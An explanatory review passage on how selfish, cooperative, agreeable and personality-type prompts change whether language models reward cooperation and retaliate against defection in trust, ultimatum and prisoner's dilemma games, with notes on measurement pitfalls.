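# How personas and system prompts change positive and negative reciprocity in language models

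## What are positive and negative reciprocity, and how are they measured in a language model?

Reciprocity is the tendency to return good or bad treatment in kind, even when doing so requires a sacrifice and brings no later benefit. Economists distinguish positive reciprocity, which is responding to kind treatment by benefiting the other party, from negative reciprocity, or retaliation, which is responding to unkind treatment by harming them. They have long studied both by having people play small games for real money. More recently, researchers have run the same games on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

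A few lines of text before a game can tell a language model to act as a selfish trader, a kind nurse or an agent that maximises its own payoff. If the model then cooperates less, it may have become less generous towards everyone, or it may only have stopped rewarding partners who treated it well or begun to punish those who treated it badly. The overall rate of cooperation does not show which of these changes occurred.

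### What does not count as reciprocity

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, exclude altruism from reciprocity, describing it as unconditional kindness. Someone who gives the same sum to a friend, a stranger and a cheat is generous, but the giving does not depend on how any of them behaved. Fehr and Gächter also exclude kindness and hostility that aim at future gain, as when a shopkeeper is pleasant to regulars so that they come back. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* describes the remaining behavior as a preference about friends and foes. A person enjoys raising a friend's payoff and lowering a foe's, whether or not her own later income changes. For a language model, the definition has to rest on choices alone, because the games do not show whether the model enjoys anything.

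Reciprocity is also harder to measure in a language model because the model may simply be following instructions. If it is prompted to defect whenever its partner has defected, its defections show that it can apply a rule. Prompts vary in how closely they dictate the behaviour under study. "You are vengeful" nearly dictates retaliation, while "You are selfish" leaves open how to respond to a partner who has behaved badly, so researchers can learn more from a change in retaliation under the selfish persona.

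Researchers also can't measure reciprocity just by asking a model about its principles. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions of principle with their choices in concrete scenarios. For GPT-4.1, the probability of following the stated principle shifted by an average of 0.62 in questions about reciprocity, compared with 0.37 across all topics. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reciprocity figure was 0.29. The exact sizes are unreliable because only four general questions dealt with reciprocity, but the gap is large enough to justify measuring what a model does in a game.

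### The games

In the trust game, as Fehr and Gächter describe it, the first player receives some money and sends any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player then returns as much of it as she likes. The share she returns is the usual measure of positive reciprocity. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and cites human averages for comparison. On average, human senders send about half their money and receivers return about 37 per cent of the tripled sum. At that rate, a sender who risks $10 gets back about $11.

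Returning money does not prove reciprocity, because a generous receiver would give money to anyone. Fehr and Gächter point to the frequent finding that receivers return more when senders have sent more, but a receiver who always returns a third of what arrives would produce the same pattern. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) describes a stricter test, which compares the receiver's choice with what she would prefer if the sender had taken no trusting action. A dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say, provides that comparison.

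The sender in a one-shot trust game moves first and has not yet been treated well or badly, so the amount sent does not measure reciprocity. A good deal of model data records first moves of this kind. For example, in the standard trust prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the model decides how much to send, and in the matching ultimatum prompt it decides how much to offer.

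The amount a model sends can be evidence of reciprocity if the model knows the partner's record. *Social Priors* (2026) gave models $10 to send and varied the record they saw. It compared models that the researchers had trained to be prosocial or antisocial, so it didn't test prompts, but the same design could be used to test them. After ten reciprocal exchanges, the antisocial models sent a generic person $7.30 and the prosocial models sent about $8.60. After three exploitative exchanges, both sent nothing, but after ten, the prosocial models sent $4.30, so studies shouldn't treat "the partner behaved badly" as a single condition.

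The ultimatum game tests for retaliation. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Rejecting any positive offer therefore costs the responder money, and rejecting a low one costs the proposer even more. Fehr and Gächter report that human responders very often reject offers below 30 per cent, and that this changes little when the stakes are high (in one experiment, the equivalent of three months' income). The game doesn't measure gratitude, because a purely selfish responder would also accept a generous offer. Economists also disagree about why responders reject offers. Some think responders are punishing a hostile intention, while others think they dislike unequal outcomes, and the basic game can't distinguish between these explanations.

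The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the only one of these games that shows both positive and negative reciprocity in the same player. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore means giving up 2 points, while defecting against a defector gains 1. A model that stops cooperating after a betrayal may be retaliating, or it may be protecting itself because it expects another betrayal. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with human players, lists beliefs about the opponent, attitudes to risk and social preferences among the things that make such play hard to interpret.

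Repetition also makes cooperation profitable for a selfish player, who benefits from a good reputation while more rounds remain. An announced final round removes that motive. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten, which suggests that its earlier cooperation was strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not be inclined to reason backwards from the final round.

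Paid punishment can measure negative reciprocity without confusing it with self-protection. In Fehr and Gächter's version, four players each start with 20 tokens and can put any number into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one earns the group 1.6 tokens but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Players then see what the others gave and can reduce another player's income, paying one token for every three they destroy. A purely selfish player who won't meet the others again would never pay to punish them. People do pay, and they punish free riders about as heavily when they will never meet them again as when they will.

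Many studies of language models use a variant in which the punisher is an outsider. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had one player divide 30 points with another while the model watched with 10 points of its own. The model could give up a set number of points, between 0 and 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. Strictly speaking, this measures readiness to enforce a norm rather than reciprocity, because nobody has treated the observer badly. A persona could change that readiness without changing how the model reacts to being mistreated itself. The models also punished differently from people. Their punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and it depended less than people's did on how many points they had to give up.

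### Counting the responses

Comparing a model with and without a persona takes three numbers. Let *a* be the chance that the model cooperates after its partner has cooperated, *d* the chance that it cooperates after its partner has defected, and *n* the chance that it cooperates with no information about the partner at all. Then

- reward response = *a* − *n*
- retaliation response = *n* − *d*

The number *n* stands for unconditional generosity, and the two differences show how far good and bad treatment move the model away from it.

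The following figures are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

| | *a* | *n* | *d* | Reward response | Retaliation response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Selfish persona | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The model cooperates less in every situation under the selfish persona. Good treatment still raises its cooperation by 0.2, but bad treatment now lowers it by only 0.1, so on this measure the model is less retaliatory. Judged by *d* alone, it would seem more retaliatory, because it now defects after 80 per cent of its partner's defections instead of 70.

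Part of that shrinkage may be an artefact. A chance cannot fall below zero or rise above one, so the retaliation response can never exceed *n* and the reward response can never exceed 1 − *n*. The invented model's retaliation response is half of its maximum at baseline (0.3 out of 0.6) and a third under the persona (0.1 out of 0.3). Its reward response drops from half of its maximum (0.2 out of 0.4) to about 29 per cent (0.2 out of 0.7), although the raw figure has not changed. Neither the raw figure nor the fraction is the one correct measure, so a result that holds on both deserves more trust than a result that appears on only one.

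Real models are often at or near these limits. Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 per cent after defection, and less than 2.7 per cent in every round. It has almost no cooperation to withdraw, so the game cannot show whether a persona has made it more likely to retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the other limit. It cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time on the opening move, 92.8 per cent after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection. With the opening move as *n*, its retaliation response is about 0.95 and its reward response is slightly negative. The reward response is negative because the model started near the ceiling and cooperated less towards the last round, which lowers *a*, so it does not mean that the other player's cooperation made the model less cooperative.

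The opening move is an imperfect stand-in for *n*, because a player who expects nine more rounds has strategic reasons to start kindly. A cleaner method gives the model a single round, with a short record of the partner's conduct in some runs and no record in others. Many studies report only *a* and *d*. The difference between them is the sum of the two responses, so it can't show how much is reward and how much is retaliation. A negative difference does show that at least one response is reversed. In Affonso's data, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection, so it must have punished cooperation, rewarded defection, or both.

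Both responses are also subject to sampling error. With 100 decisions behind each rate, the invented persona's retaliation response of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. Errors in *n* affect both responses, because *n* enters the two formulas with opposite signs. If chance makes *n* come out 0.05 too high, the reward response shrinks by 0.05 and the retaliation response grows by 0.05, which can look like a trade-off between the two dispositions when there is none. Using a separate estimate of *n* in each formula, from separate runs, removes this shared error.

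Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) use different scores in *Nicer Than Humans*, where Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The "retaliatory" score is the share of the opponent's unprovoked defections that the model answers immediately by defecting. The "forgiving" score compares the number of defections the model forgave with the number of times it kept defecting after the opponent returned to cooperation.

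The retaliatory score is close to 1 − *d* and has the same weakness as *d* alone. A program that ignored its opponent and defected at random 70 per cent of the time would score about 0.7. Fontana and colleagues therefore plot a random player's scores for comparison and add a "troublemaking" score for unprovoked defection. Both additions matter because, against mostly hostile opponents, their models often retaliated but also often defected without provocation. The forgiving score records something that *a*, *n* and *d* miss. When a partner defects and then makes amends, its last move is cooperation, so the model's reply is counted in *a* along with its replies to any other cooperation. This loses no information about strategies that depend only on the partner's last move, which the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* calls reactive, but a model that holds grudges also responds to earlier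 defections.

### Personas, system prompts and goals

A system prompt is the instruction field that whoever deploys the model fills in before the conversation starts. A persona prompt is text that gives the model a character, a personality or a biography, and it can go in the system prompt or the user's message. A goal statement can also go in either place, but it gives the model something to pursue, such as its own payoff, without describing a character. "You are a selfish person" and "maximise your own points" may lead to the same move in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, but they may lead to different choices about whether to give up points for revenge. A player who only maximises points in a one-shot game would always refuse to do so.

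Real prompts mix the rules of a game with a persona. Liu and colleagues put the rules in a system prompt and gave each simulated player a persona with an age, a gender and scores on five psychological scales, all copied from a human participant. The models resembled the human participants more closely with the personas than without them.

That second run is a baseline, in which the same model plays the same game with no persona or goal statement. A baseline can still have a system prompt. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, it is only "Standard trust-game experiment." Fontana and colleagues left personas out to observe the models' own tendencies, but their system prompt ends with a reminder to collect as many points as possible over the whole game. That is a goal statement by the definition here, so their results come from models under mild pressure to win.

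The rest of the prompt also has to stay the same across conditions, including any questions the researcher asks during the game. Models punished more when Liu and colleagues asked them to rate their own emotions during the game. If a persona condition included such a question and the baseline didn't, the two would differ in punishment even if the persona had no effect.

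## Do selfish, competitive and agreeable personas change how a model answers cooperation and defection?

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive personas and had it play against scripted partners. They first posted the study as a preprint in 2023, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so the numbers are dated. The design is still useful because, with the partners' behaviour fixed, it can show whether a persona changes the model's response to good or bad treatment or only its general level of cooperation.

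### Fifteen prompts and four partners

Phelps and Russell wrote three prompts for each disposition so that no result would depend on a single phrase. One of the cooperative prompts describes "a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork", and one of the altruistic prompts describes "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others". The selfish prompts include "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success above all else". The competitive prompts include "a ruthless equities trader" and an athlete who wants to win at any cost. In the control group, one prompt describes the model as a participant in a psychology experiment, one describes it as a helpful assistant, and one is blank.

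None of these prompts specifies how to respond to a partner who defects, which leaves that choice to the model. However, the game instructions told every persona, including the philanthropist, to earn money for itself.

Language models can react to trivial features of a prompt, so the researchers also randomly varied the capitalisation, the labels for the two moves, the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choices. They used 30 random combinations for each of the 15 prompts, which gave 450 simulated participants. Each participant played every partner three times on each of three versions of GPT-3.5 at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the model's output is. Each participant therefore played 72 games, for a total of 32,400.

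The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the cooperator earned nothing. One partner always cooperated and another always defected. The other two played tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's previous move, with one starting by cooperating and the other by defecting. The same participants also played a dictator game.

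| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The second column measures unconditional generosity. Most gifts were either nothing or two dollars, half the money. The selfish and competitive personas almost stopped giving, yet they cooperated in at least a third of the prisoner's dilemma rounds. Generosity can't explain much of that cooperation, but the prospect of further rounds might.

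Missing games weaken the comparison with the control group. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to play or gave an invalid answer, and Phelps and Russell left those games out. By their counts, about 15 per cent of the control group's prisoner's dilemma games are missing, against about 4 per cent of the cooperative group's. If the model was more likely to refuse in some situations than in others, the control average could be slightly off.

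### How each persona responded to its partner

Phelps and Russell compared partners using odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so a model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. Each value in the table below is the odds of cooperating with the constant defector divided by the odds of cooperating with the constant cooperator. A value of 1 means the partner's conduct made no difference, and a lower value means the model cooperated less with the defector. An asterisk marks a difference that was not significant at p < 0.0001, a very strict threshold the researchers chose because they had so many games.

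| Persona | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Control | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Altruistic | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.58* |
| Selfish | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.66* |
| Competitive | 1.14* | 0.89* | 0.65* |

At a ratio of 0.27, a model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time with a cooperator would cooperate about 52 per cent of the time with a defector. The models probably responded to their partners somewhat more strongly than these ratios suggest, because Phelps and Russell analysed the total for each game, including the one round in six where the model had to choose before its partner had done anything.

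The cooperative persona responded most strongly to its partner in all three versions, and the control group responded almost as strongly. Phelps and Russell suggest that GPT models may cooperate conditionally by default in such games. If so, a cooperative persona would mostly amplify that default.

They had expected this persona to play roughly like tit-for-tat, but it differed in one respect, cooperating about as much with the constant defector as with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting. The odds ratio between those two was 0.91 or 0.92 in every version, and none of the differences was significant. A strict tit-for-tat player that opened with cooperation would cooperate with the constant defector in only one round out of six. With the other partner it would cooperate in three, because each side would copy the other's last move. The odds ratio would be 0.2.

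Phelps and Russell conclude that the cooperative persona was more forgiving of constant defectors than they had predicted. It treated them almost the same as partners that defected first and then copied its moves. But this could also happen if the persona kept holding the opening defection against the copying partners. Round-by-round choices would distinguish these explanations better than totals do.

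The altruistic persona behaved very differently in the two versions of the model. In the June version, it withdrew cooperation from defectors almost as sharply as the cooperative persona did. In the November version, it cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner, including the one that always defected. This generosity was mostly unconditional, but the persona still responded slightly to how its partner behaved. Its odds of cooperating with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting were 0.45 times its odds with the one that opened by cooperating. If the lower rate was 75 per cent, the higher one was about 87 per cent.

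In the March and November versions, the competitive persona's level of cooperation did not differ significantly between any two partners. The November ratio of 0.65 would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.011), so the persona may not have ignored its partner altogether. But the March ratio is slightly in the opposite direction, and neither is close to the control group's response.

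### Why a low cooperation rate is not retaliation

The competitive persona cooperated less often than the control group (34 per cent of the time versus 56 per cent), but it responded less strongly to a partner's defection. It cooperated only slightly less with a partner that cheated it than with one that never did, and defected often against both. The control group withdrew far more of its cooperation from defectors.

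The competitive persona still cooperated in about a third of its choices, so its cooperation rate was high enough for a response to its partner to show. But without *n*, the rate of cooperation with no information about the partner, the published totals can't separate reward from retaliation. In principle, the persona could have punished defectors and cooperators by the same amount. A simpler explanation is that it weakened both reward and retaliation.

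In the June version, the selfish persona had about 1.6 times higher odds of cooperating with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating than with the partner that always cooperated. For the competitive persona, the figure was about 2. This pattern fits the payoffs better than it fits gratitude, since the constant cooperator was at least as kind. Against the constant cooperator, a player earns $42 by defecting in all six rounds and $30 by cooperating throughout. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns only $22, while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $32. A self-interested player should therefore exploit the partner who never retaliates and cooperate with the one who does. Neither persona showed a significant difference between these partners in the other two versions, so the prompt does not dependably produce this effect.

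In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT with a concern for fairness almost always cooperated in the opening round, while "selfish" GPT mostly defected. But after an opponent defected, the fair player cooperated slightly less often than the selfish one.

### Agreeableness as a score from 1 to 5

The persona of a ruthless equities trader suggests wealth and nerve as well as competitiveness. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate single traits. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

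Each model first filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times. All three scored higher on agreeableness than people usually do, averaging 4.24 to 4.27 out of 5 against a human average of 3.66. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, 100 times in each condition, with the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They faced five scripted opponents: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that chose at random, one that played tit-for-tat, and one that played grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects and always defects after that.

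The baseline prompt contained only the game. A second condition added the model's own questionnaire scores, with a sentence explaining each one. In ten more conditions, the researchers set one trait's score to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values.

With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, and GPT-3.5 cooperated less than under any other trait setting. Changing the other traits had little effect, except that extraversion affected GPT-3.5, though less than agreeableness did.

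We can learn more about reciprocity from these zeros than from most cooperation rates, because they cover both the opening round, before the model has seen any of its opponent's moves, and every later reply to cooperation or defection. All three rates needed to measure reciprocity are therefore zero, and so are the reward and retaliation responses. The disagreeable GPT-5 defects from the first round whatever its opponent does, so its defection isn't retaliation.

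This behaviour doesn't serve the model's interests well either, so the persona produced a caricature of self-interest. The game prompt told the model to collect as many points as possible in the long run, but ten straight defections against tit-for-tat earn 14 points, less than half the 30 earned by steady cooperation.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that agreeableness is the dominant factor in cooperation, but part of its dominance may come from how they described it to the models. A model given a score of 1 was told "You are highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational." A model given a score of 5 was told it was "highly cooperative and trusting". These descriptions are close to instructions about which move to choose in a game where one of the buttons is labelled "Cooperate". The descriptions of the other traits concern things like tidiness,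 worry and a taste for new ideas, not cooperation. A fairer test would describe agreeableness through behaviour unrelated to the game, such as patience with a rude neighbour.

The same problem affects the condition that used the models' own scores. An agreeableness score of about 4.3 came with the words "generally cooperative and trusting", so this condition did more than show the model its own scores. The wording also explains why raising the score to 5 changed less than lowering it to 1, since the higher setting only replaced "generally" with "highly".

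The models responded differently to the same kind of prompt. GPT-3.5 already cooperated at a high rate with the three opponents that reward cooperation. When it received its own scores, that rate hardly changed, but it cooperated much more with the constant defector and the random player, so it treated cooperators and defectors more similarly. GPT-4o also became more lenient, more so towards the random player than towards the constant defector.

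Unlike the older models, GPT-5 changed how it played against cooperative opponents. At baseline it often cooperated until the last round and then defected. With its own scores in the prompt, its cooperation with the three cooperative opponents approached 100 per cent, so it must have given up most of those final defections, earning 2 points less each time. Its cooperation with the constant defector stayed about the same. The agreeable persona therefore widened the gap between how often GPT-5 cooperated with cooperators and with defectors, whereas it narrowed that gap for GPT-3.5. These results support the claim that agreeable prompts make models less retaliatory for GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-5.

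Sakai and colleagues worry that agreeable models are easier to exploit. With agreeableness set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with the constant defector and the random player than under any other trait setting, and finished with the lowest average payoff. GPT-5 lost less. The researchers see a trend towards more selective cooperation in newer models, but they compared only three models, all from OpenAI, and ran GPT-5 at minimum reasoning effort. These choices may partly explain the pattern.

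*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) changed Mistral-Nemo's personality traits with steering vectors instead of persona prompts. These vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that researchers add while it generates text. The study scored exploitability separately from retaliation and forgiveness. According to Sakai and colleagues' summary of the results, stronger agreeableness and conscientiousness raised cooperation but also made the model easier to exploit and lowered its payoffs.

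A model with low agreeableness can also exploit its opponent. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, quotes the journal version of Sakai and colleagues' paper as concluding that the models "did not exhibit clearly exploitative behavior", even when their personalities were manipulated. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 with agreeableness set to 1 defected in every round against an opponent that always cooperated. The models scored the maximum and the opponent scored nothing. The conclusion fits the baseline and agreeable conditions much better.

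### Sixteen personality types on a small model

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used Myers-Briggs types instead of trait scores. This popular scheme sorts people along four either/or dimensions, including Thinking (deciding by logic) versus Feeling (deciding by people's feelings and values). Each of the 16 prompts named a type and listed five traits. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Every type played ten 20-round games against each of the 16 types, including itself.

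Thinking types cooperated 21.7 per cent of the time and Feeling types 76.4 per cent. The next largest difference was between introverts and extraverts, at 51.8 and 46.2 per cent. Thinking types earned slightly more, about 45.5 points per game compared with 41.2, because some Feeling types kept cooperating with partners that defected. By the definitions used here, those Feeling types were generous and retaliated little.

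When Qiu removed all information about personality, including the opponent's type, Llama cooperated only 7.4 per cent of the time. Even the Thinking personas therefore cooperated about three times as often as the model did without a persona. Without this baseline, comparing the two kinds of type would suggest that a Thinking persona makes Llama uncooperative. In Phelps and Russell's experiment, neutral prompts produced 56 per cent cooperation, so a hard-headed persona had much more room to lower cooperation in GPT-3.5 than in Llama.

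Several of the Feeling prompts say that the character values "harmony and cooperation", which raises the same doubt as the agreeableness wording. Another version of Qiu's experiment partly resolves this doubt. It gave the type's label and nickname without the list of traits, and the personas diverged slightly more. The model evidently associates these labels with ways of playing the game, even when the prompt does not spell them out.

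The opponent's label also mattered. Agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with opponents labelled as Feeling types and defected more against those labelled as Thinking types. An agent that does this in the opening round is acting on a stereotype, since its opponent hasn't yet done anything to reward or punish. The main experiment also displayed the opponent's type, so its results mix responses to the label with responses to the opponent's behaviour. The gap between Thinking and Feeling agents survived when Qiu hid the opponent's type, so that gap is fairly secure.

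The gap between Feeling and Thinking types varied a great deal between models. In Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, Feeling types were at 57.8 per cent and Thinking types at 2.1. Feeling types also scored slightly more points. Qiu suggests that they retaliated and so kept the Thinking types from profiting, although agents that could read their opponents' labels might have refused to cooperate from the start. The gap was smaller in Qwen 2.5. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personas to four small open models, including the later Gemma 4, and found mutual cooperation in about 74 per cent of rounds overall.

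Qiu tested reciprocity most directly by deleting the record of earlier rounds from the prompt. Without it, agents couldn't see what their partners had done, so they couldn't reciprocate. The average cooperation rate barely changed, from 49.0 per cent with the record to 49.3 per cent without it, and Feeling types still cooperated more than Thinking types. Qiu concludes that the personalities drove behaviour more than any tit-for-tat calculation did.

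This is good evidence that the gap between types can persist without reciprocity, but weaker evidence that reciprocity was absent. Memory could make an agent more generous to cooperators and less generous to defectors, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. If partners were reciprocating, though, they should make the same move as each other more often.

The published averages allow a rough check. The two players together earn 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. If *p* is the average rate of cooperation and *s* is the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates, then

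average payoff per player per round = 1 + 2*p* + *s*/2

With the game history, the average payoff was 43.36 points over 20 rounds, which gives an *s* of about 38 per cent. Without it, the average payoff was 44.34 points, which gives an *s* of about 46 per cent. One-sided rounds were less common when agents could remember earlier rounds, as one would expect if some agents were answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The difference is modest and has no error estimate. Finding out which types were responding, and whether they were rewarding or retaliating, would require breaking down Qiu's data by the partner's previous move.

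## Does a selfish persona stop a model from repaying trust?

The receiver in a one-shot trust game loses whatever money she sends back and has no later rounds in which to benefit from repaying, so if she cared only about her own payoff, she would keep everything. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a selfish persona may cooperate only because more rounds are coming. The amount the receiver returns is therefore the clearest measure of positive reciprocity among the standard games.

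The return still mixes two motives:

return = *g* + *k*

Here *g* is what the receiver would give the same partner in a dictator game with the same money, and *k* is the extra it returns because the partner trusted it. Only *k* is reciprocity. A selfish persona probably lowers *g*, since it almost ended dictator-game gifts in Phelps and Russell's experiment. A smaller return is therefore weak evidence that the persona also lowers *k*.

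Researchers can also vary the amount sent. If the receiver returns 40 per cent of $30 but only 20 per cent of $10, a fixed rate of generosity can't explain her behaviour.

### What the sender's transfer measures

How much the sender transfers depends heavily on what it expects from the receiver. After seeing ten exploitative exchanges, the models trained to be antisocial in *Social Priors* sent a person an average of $0.08 out of $10, but sent an average of $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.

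Expectations explain only part of the difference in how much the models send. When the partner was a chatbot user with ten reciprocal exchanges on record, the antisocial and prosocial models predicted almost the same return on a full $10 ($14.90 and $15.20), but the antisocial models sent $3.70 and the prosocial ones about $8.60. Altruism may also play a part. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some senders give money even when the receiver can't return any. A selfish persona may send less because it is less altruistic, more pessimistic about people or more averse to risk, and none of these is a change in reciprocity.

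Several recent trust games give the persona to the sender. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) compared senders cast as helpful, profit-maximising or risk-seeking assistants. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) gave senders personas and had them play against scripted receivers. Both designs can show how a persona affects trust, but not how it affects repayment.

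### Three chatbots as selfish and unselfish receivers

Between November 2023 and January 2024, researchers tested selfish personas on three early chatbots in both roles of the trust game. They used the companies' websites to play with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (later renamed Gemini). Each model played first without a persona, then with a selfish or an unselfish one. Some games had one round, some had six, and some could end at random after any round. The human comparison included 82 women, whom the researchers grouped by how much they had given in a dictator game.

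The table shows the difference, in per cent, between the share each model returned and the share people returned. "Same" means the difference was less than 10 per cent and not statistically significant. The last column lists the kinds of repeated game in which the model returned a larger share when the sender sent a larger share.

| Model and persona | One-shot game | Repeated game | Return rose with the amount sent |
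|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, none | +86 | +50 | Random ending |
| ChatGPT-4, selfish | −61 | −32 | Random ending |
| ChatGPT-4, unselfish | +150 | +47 | Random ending |
| Claude, none | +34 | −38 | Both |
| Claude, selfish | −101 | −97 | Neither |
| Claude, unselfish | +90 | −22 | Six rounds |
| Bard, none | +57 | −47 | Six rounds |
| Bard, selfish | Same | −68 | Neither |
| Bard, unselfish | +85 | −14 | Six rounds |

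In the one-shot game, all three models repaid more generously than people when they had no persona. With the selfish persona, Claude stopped repaying altogether, ChatGPT-4 still returned something, and Bard came down only to the human level. Claude's return is reported as 101 per cent below the human one. A real return can't be that low, so the figure is probably a statistical estimate that fell just below zero.

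The sender needs a third of the tripled money back to break even. Based on the 37 per cent that Affonso cites as the average return by people, ChatGPT-4 would have returned about 69 per cent without a persona and about 14 per cent with the selfish one. A sender who gave $10 to the selfish version would get back a little over $4. These figures are rough, because the people ChatGPT-4 was compared with may have returned a different share.

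The persona accounted for more of the variation in the models' choices than the model or the type of game did. Among senders, the game's effect was 18 per cent as large as the persona's. The persona's effect on senders depended heavily on the model and the game, and these interactions mattered about as much as the persona itself. Among receivers the interactions were weak, so a selfish persona changed repayment more predictably than it changed trust.

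Persona prompts don't always have the largest effect. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) studied games in which a model divides money, along with a simulated job search, and found that persona prompts moved the models less than reframing the task or applying steering vectors (also called control vectors). The chatbots' personas, by contrast, named the trait that the trust game measures, so telling a model that it is selfish came close to telling it what to do with someone else's money.

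### Less repayment, or less response to trust?

The one-shot results compare returns on the same offer, so they show how much a model repays under each persona but not whether it repays greater trust more generously. The repeated games offer some evidence on that, but the models' responses to their partners' earlier moves looked largely random, and the models adapted much less than people did. ChatGPT-4 was somewhat more consistent when it had a persona.

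Under all three personas, ChatGPT-4 returned more in the random-ending games when it was sent more. The selfish persona lowered its repayment but did not remove this pattern. Claude's returns no longer rose with the amount sent under the selfish persona, but it returned almost nothing in the repeated game, so its returns had little room to vary.

Bard provides the best evidence that a selfish persona can weaken a model's tendency to return more when it is sent more. In the six-round games, Bard's returns rose with the amount sent when it had no persona, but not when it had the selfish one. With the selfish persona, it still returned about a third as much as people did, so it had some room to respond. However, the table shows only whether a positive correlation appeared, and two nearly equal correlations can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Bard also showed no such correlation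 without a persona in the random-ending games.

Even a clear response in a repeated game could be strategic. With every persona, ChatGPT-4 returned a larger share in both kinds of repeated game than in the one-shot game. A selfish receiver has reason to do this, because a sender who gets money back will probably send more next time.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) built a version of the game around this incentive. Self-interested agents changed partners and roles after each round, and some could gossip about how others had behaved. The gossiping agents generally earned more over the long run, especially when they ran on reasoning models. Only investment creates new money, so their higher earnings suggest that senders invested more, presumably because receivers had a reputation to protect. Selfish agents can evidently sustain this kind of exchange without caring about the agents who trust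 them.

The chatbot experiment also has several design weaknesses. The models played against themselves, so in the repeated games a change in the receiver's behaviour may partly reflect a change in the sender's. The researchers collected the games in batches, and answers from the same batch may not be independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. They also assigned the personas after the unprompted games, in the same chat, so a model could see its earlier choices and may have stuck close to them or exaggerated the contrast. A fresh chat for each persona would have avoided this.

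### Repayment in newer models

More recent models differ a good deal in how much repayment they predict. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1-Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, to find what share of the money each model predicts a receiver will return when the model has little evidence.

The method starts with an arbitrary return rate, such as 0.9, and uses it to generate five past exchanges in which senders invested $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The model reads these and predicts the share that a receiver would return in a new exchange. The method then generates five new exchanges from that prediction, and the process repeats 30 times.

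Yan and colleagues describe the model's starting expectation as a probability distribution with two parameters, α and β, whose mean is α/(α + β). After five exchanges, an ideal reasoner would predict

(α + dollars returned) / (α + β + dollars received)

The receivers always get $75 in total. Each prediction lies between the rate in the examples and the model's expectation, so over many repetitions the arbitrary starting rate stops mattering and the predictions come to reflect the model's expectation.

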